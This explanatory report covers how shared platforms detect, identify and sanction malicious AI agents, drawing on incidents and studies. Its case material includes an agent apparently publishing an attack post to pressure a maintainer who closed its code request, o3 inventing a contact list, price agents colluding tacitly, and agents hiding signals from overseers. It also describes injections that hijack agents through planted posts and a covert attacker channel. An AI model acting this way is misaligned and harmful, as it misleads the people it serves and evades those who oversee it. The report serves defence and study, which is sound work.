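# Detecting and sanctioning malicious AI agents on shared platforms

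## What malicious agents do on shared platforms and who can act against them

Detecting and sanctioning malicious AI agents means finding the automated participants that harm others on a shared online service, limiting what they can do there, and holding someone accountable for them. Platforms have long done similar work against spam, fraud and fake accounts. Newer agents, built on language models, can trade, post and write code unsupervised for long stretches. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) find such agents in shared software projects, online marketplaces and card payments. The firms they consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to one another by design, so much of the evidence on misbehaviour comes from experiments, open-source projects and one unusual forum.

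Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account on the code-hosting site GitHub submitted a minor performance improvement that was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed the request (Willison, 2026). The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post, which accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping".

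In mid-February an anonymous person came forward as the operator of the agent, which was called MJ Rathbun. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he described the project as a "social experiment". He had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and ran it with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents. He apologised and claimed that he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before it went up. These details all come from one anonymous person, and the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, lists the deployer as unknown.

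### Four kinds of misbehaving agent

An AI agent is software built on a language model that works in a loop. It plans a step towards its task, acts through a tool or an account, observes the result and repeats. Reid and colleagues define agents by this loop, so a program that answers one prompt and stops does not count. The model plans each step, and a surrounding program turns its output into actions such as posts or payments and feeds the results back to the model.

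An agent's owner, sometimes called the "principal", is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that can be held responsible for it. The platform operator runs the shared service, sets its rules and can restrict access to it. A malicious agent harms others on the platform because its owner designed it to, because an outsider has taken it over, or because it arrived at a harmful strategy by itself. An agent that is merely faulty can do as much damage, but it is not malicious in any of these senses.

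Whatever the cause, outsiders see only an account doing something harmful. The agent's owner could have ordered the attack on Shambaugh, or a stranger could have planted an instruction in something the agent read. The agent might also have chosen public pressure as a way to get its code accepted, or the model might have drifted from its task. If the owner told the truth, he did not order the attack, but the post itself does not show which of the other explanations is right.

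On Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, owners write text files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of harmful posts on the forum, notes that an owner can write spam or manipulation into those files, and that an agent whose model lacks adequate guardrails can then carry it out at scale. One account offered other agents free access to a Claude model and told them to route their traffic through an outside server, whose operator could then have read every prompt and tampered with every reply. The account's owner appears to have designed the offer as a trap, though a hijacked agent could have posted the same text.

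**An outsider can hijack an agent**, usually through prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in material that the agent reads as part of its work, and the model follows them. Reid and colleagues describe Moltbook posts that told the agents reading them to upvote something, follow an account, or run a command containing their own credentials. They cite a risk assessment in which Riegler and Gautam counted 506 injection attempts in 72 hours, 60 of them duplicates from one actor. The attacker can also keep control after the first message. In a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs, an injection made an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection and then take messages from the attacker through it. The agent's owner may have intended no harm, but the agent's subsequent actions still come from the owner's account.

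An agent can cause harm through a strategy it develops itself. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, several sellers on a marketplace that forbids collusion each tell an agent to maximise profit. Each agent observes that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, and the agents settle well above the competitive price without communicating. Agents built on language models have behaved this way in simulations. The field evidence that Reid and colleagues cite concerns simpler pricing software. After German petrol stations adopted it, their margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors. The owner of a colluding agent profits from the misconduct and so has little reason to look for it.

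Some agents that disrupt shared platforms are merely faulty. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 model, while helping to organise an event, invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a fitting name, and the rest took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent more than eight hours each over four days searching for it, while humans kept telling them that there was no list. The Village eventually banned o3 after months of similar fabrications, which was a sensible remedy even though nobody had meant any harm.

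A fine may deter someone who builds scams, but it does little about a stranger who hijacks other people's agents. A platform also cannot deter an agent as it might deter an employee, because, as Reid and colleagues note, agents have transient identities and are not subject to dismissal or liability. Penalties therefore have to fall on the owner, though a platform can restrict the agent's access directly.

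Malicious agents may show no visible misconduct to classify. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which two agents on a shared message board coordinate to deceive a human user by hiding signals in posts that look innocuous to an overseer. The scenario combines techniques from separate research papers.

### Who can detect, sanction and suspend

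What anyone can do about a malicious agent depends on which rules bind the parties. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, which they negotiate among themselves or take from a mediating party such as a marketplace. Open environments have no central authority, and participants choose which standards to adopt.

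| Tier | Who can detect | Who can sanction | Who can suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The organisation, from its own logs | The organisation, which can reconfigure or retire its own agents | The organisation, for every agent |
| Federated governance | Each owner for its own agents; the platform operator for patterns across owners | The platform operator, or arbitrators whom the agreement names | The owner can stop the agent; the platform operator can shut it out of the platform |
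| Open environments | Each participant, for what reaches its own agents | Nobody with binding power; others can refuse to deal | The owner, if anyone |

Acting against malicious agents is difficult even with full authority. Agents can act faster than human reviewers can follow, and any helpers an agent has launched may keep running after someone shuts it down, unless the stop signal also reaches them.

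Under shared rules, the harder problem is that each party sees only part of what happens. Owners keep their own agents' logs, and the platform operator sees what passes between agents but not what led any of them to act. Each of the colluding price agents would look normal on its own. An operator that compares prices across sellers could notice them rising together and suspend the agents from trading, which is the remedy Reid and colleagues propose. A completed deal is harder to undo, because neither side can reverse it alone and disputes take as long as people or legal processes need to settle them.

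In the open tier, no party has the authority to issue identities to everyone or enforce a shutdown. Reid and colleagues advise organisations there to treat every unknown agent as a possible adversary, cap what their own agents can spend and do, and share incident reports.

Real platforms do not fit neatly into one row. A forum with an operator looks federated because the operator can remove accounts. But Reid and colleagues place customers in the open tier if they cannot be relied on to follow the terms of participation, and a forum that admits nearly anyone has many such members. The Matplotlib affair spanned both tiers. Shambaugh could close the request and GitHub could have suspended the account, but the blog post was on the agent's own website, and only the agent's owner, whom nobody could name, could switch it off.

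### How much harm: the Moltbook study

The nearest thing to a count of harmful activity on a platform meant for agents comes from Moltbook, a forum. 10a Labs used the forum's API to download 228,684 posts that about 39,500 accounts had published from 28 January to 13 February 2026. After translating the posts that were not in English, the researchers had a language model classify each post as benign or not benign, then sort the posts that were not benign into toxic, manipulative or malicious. A post that fitted several categories went into the most severe.

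The model marked 41,793 posts, or 18.28%, as harmful. It labelled 8,453 posts (3.7%) toxic, meaning open hostility or harassment, 29,449 (12.88%) manipulative, and 3,378 (1.48%) malicious, meaning explicit exploitation such as scams, credential theft and commands meant to run on the reader's machine. The remaining 513 harmful posts got no second label.

Seven in ten of the harmful posts in the headline figure were labelled "manipulative", which is also the weakest part of the classification. 10a Labs had experts review about 400 posts across the categories and refine the model's instructions as they went. The experts disagreed with the model most often over manipulation, and 10a Labs warns that the category may capture too much in agent communities. The definition includes fear appeals, false authority, urgency and anti-human rhetoric, so much theatrical writing could qualify on a forum with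 popular threads about an AI church and sovereign empires. Without that category, toxic and malicious posts together make up about 5.2% of all posts.

The 1.48% figure is more reliable because a cybersecurity specialist reviewed the posts that the model had flagged as malicious. That review helps rule out false alarms, but it cannot reveal malicious posts that the model had labeled benign. Only the small mixed sample provides evidence about those.

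Harmful posts appeared in the forum's ordinary discussions of trading, tools and automation, where an agent looking for practical instructions would encounter them. The number of posts per account varied widely. The largest cluster, a trading-signal scam, made up 6.13% of malicious posts and came from two accounts, with roughly a hundred posts each. A cluster of cryptocurrency scam links made up 3.32% and came from 112 accounts, with about one post each. A limit on posts per account would slow the trading-signal scam but would not affect the cryptocurrency links.

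The most extreme bursts came on 31 January, from two accounts that a single person probably controlled. One campaign repeated a slogan about trading upvotes and posted 4,999 times in one minute. Another hid fake system instructions in a friendly greeting to make other agents upvote and follow, and it peaked at 1,018 posts in a minute. Together the campaigns produced 7,179 posts. If the classifier counted all of them as harmful, one person was probably responsible for about a sixth of the harmful total. Moltbook did not introduce a test to keep humans from posting as agents until early February, and 10a Labs notes that people could get past it by hand or with a language model.

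It is unclear how many of these accounts were agents. 404 Media describes "a huge amount of clearly human activity" on the forum, and one analysis cited by 10a Labs estimates that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence. Security researchers cited by Reid and colleagues could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million registered agents. 10a Labs says its findings hold either way, because a malicious instruction is dangerous to the agent that reads it whether a human or an agent wrote it.

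That reply is valid for exposure, but 1.48% is not the share of agents that are malicious, which the study did not measure. 10a Labs also did not test how many agents obeyed what they read. The figures end in mid-February 2026 and may not reflect the forum since then.

### From identification to appeal

Suppose the offer of free model access appeared on a marketplace whose operator wanted to deal with it. The operator would first need to identify the account's owner, since otherwise the same person could return under a new name or run a hundred accounts at once. It would also need a record of what the agent had posted and done. It would then have to detect the offer among mostly harmless posts. At the Moltbook rate, about one post in 68 is malicious.

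A flag is only a suspicion. To confirm it, someone has to establish that the offer is a trap and, as far as possible, whether the owner set the trap or a stranger hijacked the agent. A confirmed finding can lower the agent's reputation score, which others check before dealing with it. A penalty takes money or privileges from the owner. Suspension has to stop the agent, any helpers it launched and any work it left running. On appeal, an owner whose agent was hijacked can present the evidence and ask for the account back.

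Operators cannot always confirm that an account is malicious before suspending it. When an account publishes 5,000 posts in a minute, the operator has to suspend it first and have a specialist read the posts afterwards. Some of the owners cut off this way will have done nothing wrong.

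## Tying each agent to an owner and keeping a record of what it does

Suspending an account punishes its owner only if a new account is hard to get. The same holds for fines and low reputation scores, because an owner who can easily get a new account can abandon the one with the unpaid fine or low score. Ford and Strauss (2008) argued that failures of accountability online usually come from disposable identities, not from anonymity. A platform can punish a user effectively without ever learning their real name, provided the user cannot replace their pseudonym.

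Disposable identities make two kinds of abuse easy. Whitewashing means abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities to pose as many independent participants, for instance by running fifty agents that all vouch for the same seller.

### Why free identities burden everyone

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how computers that know each other only through messages could tell whether two identities are different parties. If no central authority vouches for identities, a computer can only test them by setting a task that two parties could do but one could not. For example, it might send every identity a puzzle at the same time, each taking a minute of computing, and reject any identity that answers late. Douceur proved that one party can still pass such tests under several identities in many cases.

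An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants, rounded down. If some honest owners run their agents on old laptops, the registration puzzle has to be easy enough for a laptop, and an attacker who rents a thousand times that computing power can register a thousand identities. Most platforms register newcomers as they arrive. If they also test them one at a time, the attacker does not need the extra power, because the same machine can solve one puzzle after another without limit.

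Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers does not help much. If a newcomer needs q vouchers, attackers who already hold q accepted identities can admit as many more as they like. If honest members run their checks at different times, even one attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of q members and gain |C|/q identities, rounded down, where |C| is the number of honest members. With 1,000 honest members and 20 required vouchers, that makes 50 identities. A voting system built to withstand hostile control of a third of all identities would then withstand only one hostile party in every 150.

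Douceur concluded that large systems need an authority to certify identities, although the authority can be implicit. For example, a system that tells machines apart by internet address relies on the organizations that assign addresses, and a platform that asks for a phone number relies on phone companies. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. In practice, someone has to check people by hand or in person, which can be costly and slow in a large system. The authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities.

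A platform that stopped simultaneous duplicates would still face whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, modelled a large population whose members repeatedly meet random partners. Members can change their names, they eventually leave, and they occasionally cheat by mistake. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have earned a good reputation. This arrangement is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone, and Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation.

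Suppose an established account can make $100 from a scam before losing all its customers, and opening a new account is free. If new accounts can trade on the same terms as established ones, the owner can repeat the scam indefinitely. The platform could restrict new accounts so that each gives up $120 in profit before it reaches full standing. The owner would then lose $20 on every scam. An honest newcomer would also give up $120, because it can't prove its honesty in advance.

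Friedman and Resnick considered ways around this. A platform can charge for each name and then trust newcomers at once, but the fee keeps out honest people who would earn less than the fee. A refundable deposit keeps out fewer people, but still excludes those who cannot raise the money. They also proposed free names that nobody can replace. An intermediary checks that a person has not yet had a name on the platform, then signs a new one without seeing it, using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. Each person gets exactly one name, and the intermediary cannot link it to them.

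### What each identity scheme proves

Agent platforms do not need to limit each owner to one account, since an owner may have good reasons to run many agents. On Moltbook, the owners researchers could identify had an average of almost 90 registered agents each. A platform can allow this if it is able to group accounts by owner and apply its limits and penalties to the whole group. Five kinds of scheme offer some help with this, at very different prices.

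| Scheme | What the platform learns | Cost | Effect on privacy | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared label | What the agent claims to be | Almost nothing | Little | Amazon's terms require it; agents can ignore the rule |
| Signed web request | Which key holder sent the request | Some engineering on both sides | Little, if one key covers many users | Some large agent services sign |
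| Credential tied to a verified owner | Who answers for the agent | Identity checks, and staff to handle theft and loss | The issuer learns the owner's identity | Mostly payments and banking |
| Registry | That somebody entered this agent | Low for each entry | A public entry lets others trace the agent | Early, with no common registry across platforms |
| Proof of personhood | That one distinct human stands behind the account | Meetings or special hardware | Ranges from light to biometric | Mostly for human accounts |

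A self-declared label is a line of text that an agent sends with each web request. Amazon's terms of service require agents to include one, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace* (2026). Any program can omit the label or copy another agent's, so it identifies only the agents whose makers are honest. The requirement still gives the platform a rule to enforce, because an agent that hides its label breaks the terms even if it does nothing else wrong.

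Signing makes the label hard to copy. The company behind an agent creates a pair of linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent's software signs parts of each request, such as the destination and an expiry time, with the secret key, and the platform checks the signature with the published key. The expiry time stops an eavesdropper from reusing an old request. The internet's main standards body approved a format for such signatures in 2024, and OpenAI adopted it for its ChatGPT agent in 2025. But a signature often identifies the company that runs the service rather than the individual owner. Signing alone also doesn't prevent Sybil attacks, since anyone can generate a thousand keys in seconds.

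A verified credential fills that gap. An issuer checks the owner's documents and certifies that a given key belongs to that owner's agent, perhaps with a list of what the agent may do. Payment companies are adapting their existing customer checks. PYMNTS's year-end review *2025* (2025) describes a partnership of this kind between Worldpay, a payment processor, and Trulioo, an identity-checking firm. The issuer can protect privacy by showing platforms only a stable pseudonym and revealing the owner after proven misconduct. A criminal can still buy or steal a real person's credential, or hijack an honest owner's agent that has one.

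Registries, such as the ERC-8004 registry on the Ethereum blockchain, list agents with their keys and contact details, which helps a platform find out whom to notify about an agent. If entries are cheap, a Sybil attacker can fill a registry with fake identities as easily as a forum.

Proof of personhood aims to give each person only one credential without requiring a name. Ford and Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", gatherings at which each attendee receives one online persona. If all the gatherings take place at the same moment, nobody can attend two, which meets Douceur's requirement that identities be checked simultaneously. The World network issues a comparable credential to people who let a device scan their irises. A banned person then cannot return with a new credential of their own, but the platform cannot fine someone whose name it does not know, and people can rent out their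 credentials.

A verified credential seems worthwhile for a marketplace that handles money, along with signed requests to show that the right agent is using it. A discussion forum could reasonably require only proof of personhood. Neither can yet rely on a common standard, as Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure in August 2026.

### Amazon's dispute with Meta and Perplexity

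Meta released Muse, an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf, on 8 September 2026. Amazon began blocking it on the evening of 20 September, and customers who had sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

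Amazon said that Meta had never told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, because it draws them from secure storage without reading them. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds Meta's claims that Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions and that a monitoring agent approves whatever Muse sends online. None of these claims addresses whether Muse identified itself, and Meta did not respond to the three news outlets that asked it about the block. Amazon confirmed that it blocked Muse, but its claim that Muse did not identify itself remains an allegation.

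Amazon's reported complaints did not include theft or purchases that customers had not asked for. Amazon also has a commercial interest, since it runs its own shopping agents and objected that outside agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. If Amazon's account is right, it recognised Muse without a label. Recognising one popular product from a large company is probably easier than recognising thousands of agents that people run at home.

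Amazon had already sued Perplexity in November 2025 over another agent, an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that logs into customers' accounts and places orders. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but stays kept it from taking effect.

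On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that the act "contemplates access by a person" and that the agent is "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". On that reasoning, the customer accessed Amazon's servers. The court relied partly on Comet's design, which routed the traffic through the customer's device, so a court might rule differently on an agent that connects from its maker's servers.

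MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, an option the appeals court had left open. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December a district judge had dismissed some of the amended claims but allowed those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Neither company has won the case yet. In the meantime, a platform is in a stronger legal position if its terms of service state the identification rule and its customers have clearly agreed to them.

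### The banks' blocks

On 22 October 2026 the news site Axios reported that large US banks had detected AI agents inside customers' accounts. It said some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to exceed their users' instructions. Reuters confirmed through two people familiar with the matter that major banks were blocking such agents. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* attributes the claim that agents exceeded their instructions to Axios.

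Morgan Stanley, which has begun blocking outside agents, said it had seen no "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps* quotes remarks in which Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, called outside agents too risky to admit freely. The brokerage Charles Schwab, which blocks Muse and other agents, gave the only indication of scale. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it blocked attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. This evidence supports calling the blocks a precaution, but it does not establish that malicious agents are widespread.

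In many of these cases the customer had given the agent a username and password. Sharing a password makes an identity scheme much less useful, because the bank's systems register the agent as the customer. If money goes missing, bank staff may be unable to tell whether the customer or the agent ordered the transfer. The agent also gets all the customer's permissions, including ones it does not need. A banking source told Reuters that such access is not automatically unauthorised when the customer volunteered the password. The bank's terms may still forbid it, according to Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts*.

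Banks are offering narrower access instead. Citi lets approved providers read account data but not move money. Schwab is building a connection through which agents could check balances and do research. It will use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools, but Schwab's permissions, not the standard, limit agents to reading. Liability for mistaken payments is still unsettled. Bank of America is working on rules to assign it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

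### What the record must contain

Knowing who owns an agent is not enough to establish what it did. *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) gives the example of a small finance team whose agent sorts invoice emails. Someone installs an extension (an add-on that gives the agent new abilities) that is advertised as a tool for reconciling invoices and requests broad access to email and files. A week later, a supplier calls because the agent has forwarded a confidential attachment. Nobody can establish which extension ran or what it sent, and the marketplace that distributed it cannot confirm who published it.

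Bouzoukas proposes that a marketplace's own records should show what ran, what access it had at the time, what it changed, and when it was stopped. The table gives these four items for the invoice case, using invented details.

| Question | What to record | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| What ran? | Agent, owner, model and extensions, with versions and publishers | The finance team's agent with version 1.3 of the reconciliation extension |
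| With what access? | The credential in use and its permissions at that moment | All email; reading and writing on the shared drive |
| What did it change? | Each action, its target, its result and any human approval | Sent one attachment to an outside address, without approval |
| When did it stop? | Time and author of the stop order; time of the last action | Order at 10:02, last action at 10:05 |

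The version numbers matter because a publisher can change an extension after people have installed it. Bouzoukas wants marketplaces to verify each publisher's signature and track versions, so that nobody can hide a bad extension's origin by uploading it again. The last row gives two times because a log with only the stop order would not show that the extension kept working for another three minutes.

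For agents that might have been hijacked, the record must also include what the agent read just before it acted. Without that, a reviewer cannot tell whether the agent was following its owner's instructions or a stranger's. Usually only the owner has the instructions and outside web pages the agent read, so platforms have to require owners to keep them. These records can contain private correspondence, so the platform should restrict access to them and delete them after a fixed period.

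### Making the record hard to rewrite

A log settles a dispute only if nobody could have quietly changed it. Tamper-evident logs rely on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string called its hash. Changing one character of the text produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another text with the same one. Each new hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

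hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two texts. If someone edits entry 40 to remove the forwarded attachment, the stored hash h₄₀ no longer matches the entry. Replacing h₄₀ breaks the match at entry 41, and so on to the end of the log.

An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from entry 40 onwards. The platform can expose this by regularly sending the latest hash to outsiders, such as an auditor and the agents' owners, who can compare it with the log later. Entries added since the last hash was sent can still be changed without detection, so a platform that sends hashes once a day could lose a day of evidence. Sending them every minute would reduce the possible loss to a minute.

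Checking a whole chain would require handing over every entry, including other customers' dealings. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, until a single hash covers the entire log. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million entries, the platform discloses that entry and about 20 hashes.

An agent should not keep its own log, partly because hashes cannot reveal that an entry was false when it was written. An agent's account of its work is also model output and can be made up, like the contact list that o3 invented in AI Village. A hijacked agent poses a greater risk because the attacker can use any permission the agent holds. If the agent can delete log entries, the attacker can have it erase the message that hijacked it. The program that carries out the agent's actions should write the log instead, using a credential that the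 agent cannot access and that can add entries but not change or remove them. The platform can store the agent's explanation alongside the log, marked as the agent's claim.

That arrangement protects the log from the agent but not from the owner, who controls the surrounding program when an agent runs at home, as MJ Rathbun did. The platform can log every request that reaches its own service and require owners to submit hashes of their private logs at regular intervals. An owner then could not invent a hijacking after a complaint arrives. An owner who planned the fraud from the start could still plant a fake injection in the log before submitting the hash, so an on-time hash does not prove the owner's innocence.

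## Detecting abnormal behaviour in a single agent

Once a platform has tied accounts to owners and kept a reliable log, its operator can look for agents that misbehave. Some misconduct matches a known pattern, such as a scam link that the operator has already blocked. For other misconduct, the operator can use anomaly detection, which flags behaviour that departs from a learned or specified model of normal behaviour. This means it can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but also that it flags honest agents when they do something new.

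### From events to an alert

An anomaly detector collects events, turns them into features (numbers that describe behaviour), and learns a baseline from past behaviour. It then scores new behaviour against that baseline and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

Suppose an agent buys stock for a small reseller on a marketplace and usually requests about two refunds a day. On Tuesday it requests 14. The events are entries in the marketplace's log, and the feature is the number of refund requests per day. For the baseline, the operator takes the previous 30 days, when the agent averaged 2 requests a day with a standard deviation of 1.5. (The standard deviation measures how far a typical day lies from the average.) The score is the distance from the average in standard deviations:

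z = (x − μ) / σ = (14 − 2) / 1.5 = 8

Here x is Tuesday's count, μ the average and σ the standard deviation. With a threshold of 4, any day with more than 8 requests raises an alert, and Tuesday's count is well above 8.

A score of 8 means that 14 requests are very unusual for this agent, but it doesn't establish fraud. The agent could have made all 14 because a supplier shipped a faulty batch, in which case it is right to return the whole batch, or because a stranger hijacked it to collect refunds.

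Whether a detector flags an agent depends partly on which feature it scores. An agent might go from 40 purchases a day to 280 during a holiday sale, but still request refunds on 5% of them. A detector that scores the share of purchases with refund requests would not flag the agent's behaviour during the sale as unusual.

A new agent has no 30-day history, so the operator has to compare it with similar accounts. If other resellers' agents average 12 requests a day with a standard deviation of 3, a new reseller's agent that makes 14 is only 0.67 standard deviations above the average. This works if the operator has chosen the right peers. A reseller's agent would look suspicious from its first day if the operator compared it with agents that shop for households.

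Slow changes are harder to catch. Suppose the requests rise by one every five days and reach 14 after two months. If the operator recalculates the baseline daily from the last 30 days, the baseline rises too. When the agent reaches 14 requests, the average is 10.9 and the standard deviation about 2.3, so the score is only about 1.35. A baseline fixed in the first month would still give a score of 8, but it would also flag every business that grows. An operator can keep both baselines and have someone review accounts where the two give different results.

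### What the operator can observe

Researchers have replaced the refund count with richer features, including the order of an agent's actions and the numbers inside its model. A marketplace cannot observe many of these features when agents run on other people's machines. It can log orders, payments, requests to its own service and messages on its own channels, but not an agent's instructions, reasoning or dealings elsewhere.

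| What the detector examines | Data it needs | What a marketplace has for outside agents |
|---|---|---|
| Order of actions | Every tool call, with its input, output and position | Calls to the marketplace's own service |
| Messages between agents | Message text, senders and recipients; sometimes roles and permissions | Messages on its own channels, and roles as owners declare them |
| System signals and meaning | Running times, model calls and the text the model produces | Request times and messages |
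| Activations | Numbers from inside the model as it responds | Nothing |
| Answers to questions | Messages, declared role and replies | All of it, if agents have to answer |

The marketplace could require owners to submit the internal data it lacks. An honest owner who fears that their agent could be hijacked has good reason to cooperate, but a malicious owner can send data from a harmless run. Methods that use an agent's internal data are therefore most useful to the agent's owner or to a platform that hosts the agents.

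### The order of an agent's actions

A planted instruction can make an agent skip a step or call its tools in an unusual order. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that looks for such changes in logs from a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that records what passes between them. The detector does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

One test agent directs patients to the right clinic department. It looks up keywords for the patient's symptoms, analyses the description, and then fetches a checklist from each relevant department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact them in either order. Three departments would allow six orders, and a detector that memorised whole sequences would need an example of each.

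TraceAegis avoids this by sorting the tools into levels by where they appear in normal runs. Departments whose order can vary share a level. The detector then splits the run into two short units, one leading to orthopaedics and one to psychiatry. For each kind of unit, a language model summarises the inputs in the normal logs as a rule, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

Each new run goes through two checks. The first compares its units with those found in normal runs, and the second compares the run with the rules. If the agent contacts a department before looking up the symptoms, the run fails the first check because normal runs contain no such unit. If the agent takes the usual steps but sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the run passes the first check but fails the second.

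Liu and colleagues tested the detector on the clinic agent and on an agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they generated 1,300 benign runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half the abnormal runs used unfamiliar sequences, and the other half used familiar sequences with something wrong in the content. For comparison, they had language models judge the runs without the learned structure.

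They report precision, which is the share of flagged runs that are truly abnormal, and recall, which is the share of abnormal runs that the detector flags. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the clinic agent, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 reached an F1 of 0.965 (precision 0.967, recall 0.963), compared with 0.850 for DeepSeek-V3 alone. On the purchasing agent, TraceAegis achieved its best F1, 0.936, with GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.648 alone. The learned structure helped most with familiar sequences. TraceAegis caught 148 of the 150 clinic runs with such sequences, compared with 113 for DeepSeek-V3 alone.

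Results depend heavily on the model. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, more than a quarter of the clinic runs that TraceAegis flagged were harmless. The published figures imply that about half of the test runs were abnormal, so precision would be much lower on a platform where attacks are rare.

Liu and colleagues also tried the detector at a technology company whose internal testers attacked a working agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The detector caught 132 of the 140 runs (94.3%) in which the testers had tampered with the sequence. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a public code repository made the agent write its report before it had verified the findings. No single step looked malicious, so a filter that examined steps one at a time would probably have missed the attack. Because all 140 runs were attacks, this result does not show how often the detector raises false alarms.

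All three agents follow a fixed workflow. A shopping agent has a much freer task and might compare prices, ask the seller a question, or abandon the purchase halfway. Any legitimate sequence missing from the normal logs fails the first check. The operator can add the sequence to the logs, but TraceAegis never discards a relationship it has learned, so if a malicious run gets into the normal logs by mistake, its pattern counts as normal until someone rebuilds the baseline.

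A marketplace could still use this approach for procedures whose steps can legitimately occur in only a few sequences. Refunds are a good candidate because the purchase, and usually the delivery, should come before the refund, and the marketplace logs each step itself.

### Messages between agents

An agent can also do harm by sending messages that push other agents into harmful actions. To trace such influence, *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents a system as a graph in which the points are agents and tools, and the arrows are the messages and tool calls between them.

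Before the system starts, a language model reads the description of each agent's role and tools and drafts a list of normal and risky paths through the graph. Security experts then correct the list. While the system runs, other models check each agent for actions outside its role and each message for planted instructions. The detector also compares the path of events with the listed risky paths. If a path looks risky but nothing along it looks abnormal, the case goes to a person.

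He and colleagues demonstrate this on an email assistant whose three agents classify incoming mail, summarise it and write replies. In one attack, an outsider's email causes the assistant to send false information in the user's name. Legitimate automatic replies can take the same path, so the detector also had to examine the message's contents and the recipient's address. In a second demonstration, on Microsoft's general-purpose agent system Magentic-One, the attacker disguised malicious code as a request for a summary.

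The detector caught the attacks in both systems, which shows that the method can work, but two case studies can't establish how often it misses an attack or flags a harmless run. The method also needs monitoring hooks inside the system and a description of every agent's role. A company has these for its own agents, but a marketplace has only what outside owners choose to declare.

*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces XG-Guard, a detector designed to find malicious agents in a team that is discussing a shared task. It needs less information, using only the text of the messages and a record of who sent them to whom.

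XG-Guard converts each agent's message into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It does the same for each token (a word or part of a word), because an attack may take up only a few words of an otherwise ordinary message. It then adds information about the other agents that each agent communicates with. The average over all agents represents the conversation's theme, and an agent's anomaly score is its distance from that average.

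The detector trains only on harmless conversations, learning to match each agent with the theme of its own conversation rather than that of another. It should therefore depend less on particular kinds of attack than a detector trained on labelled examples.

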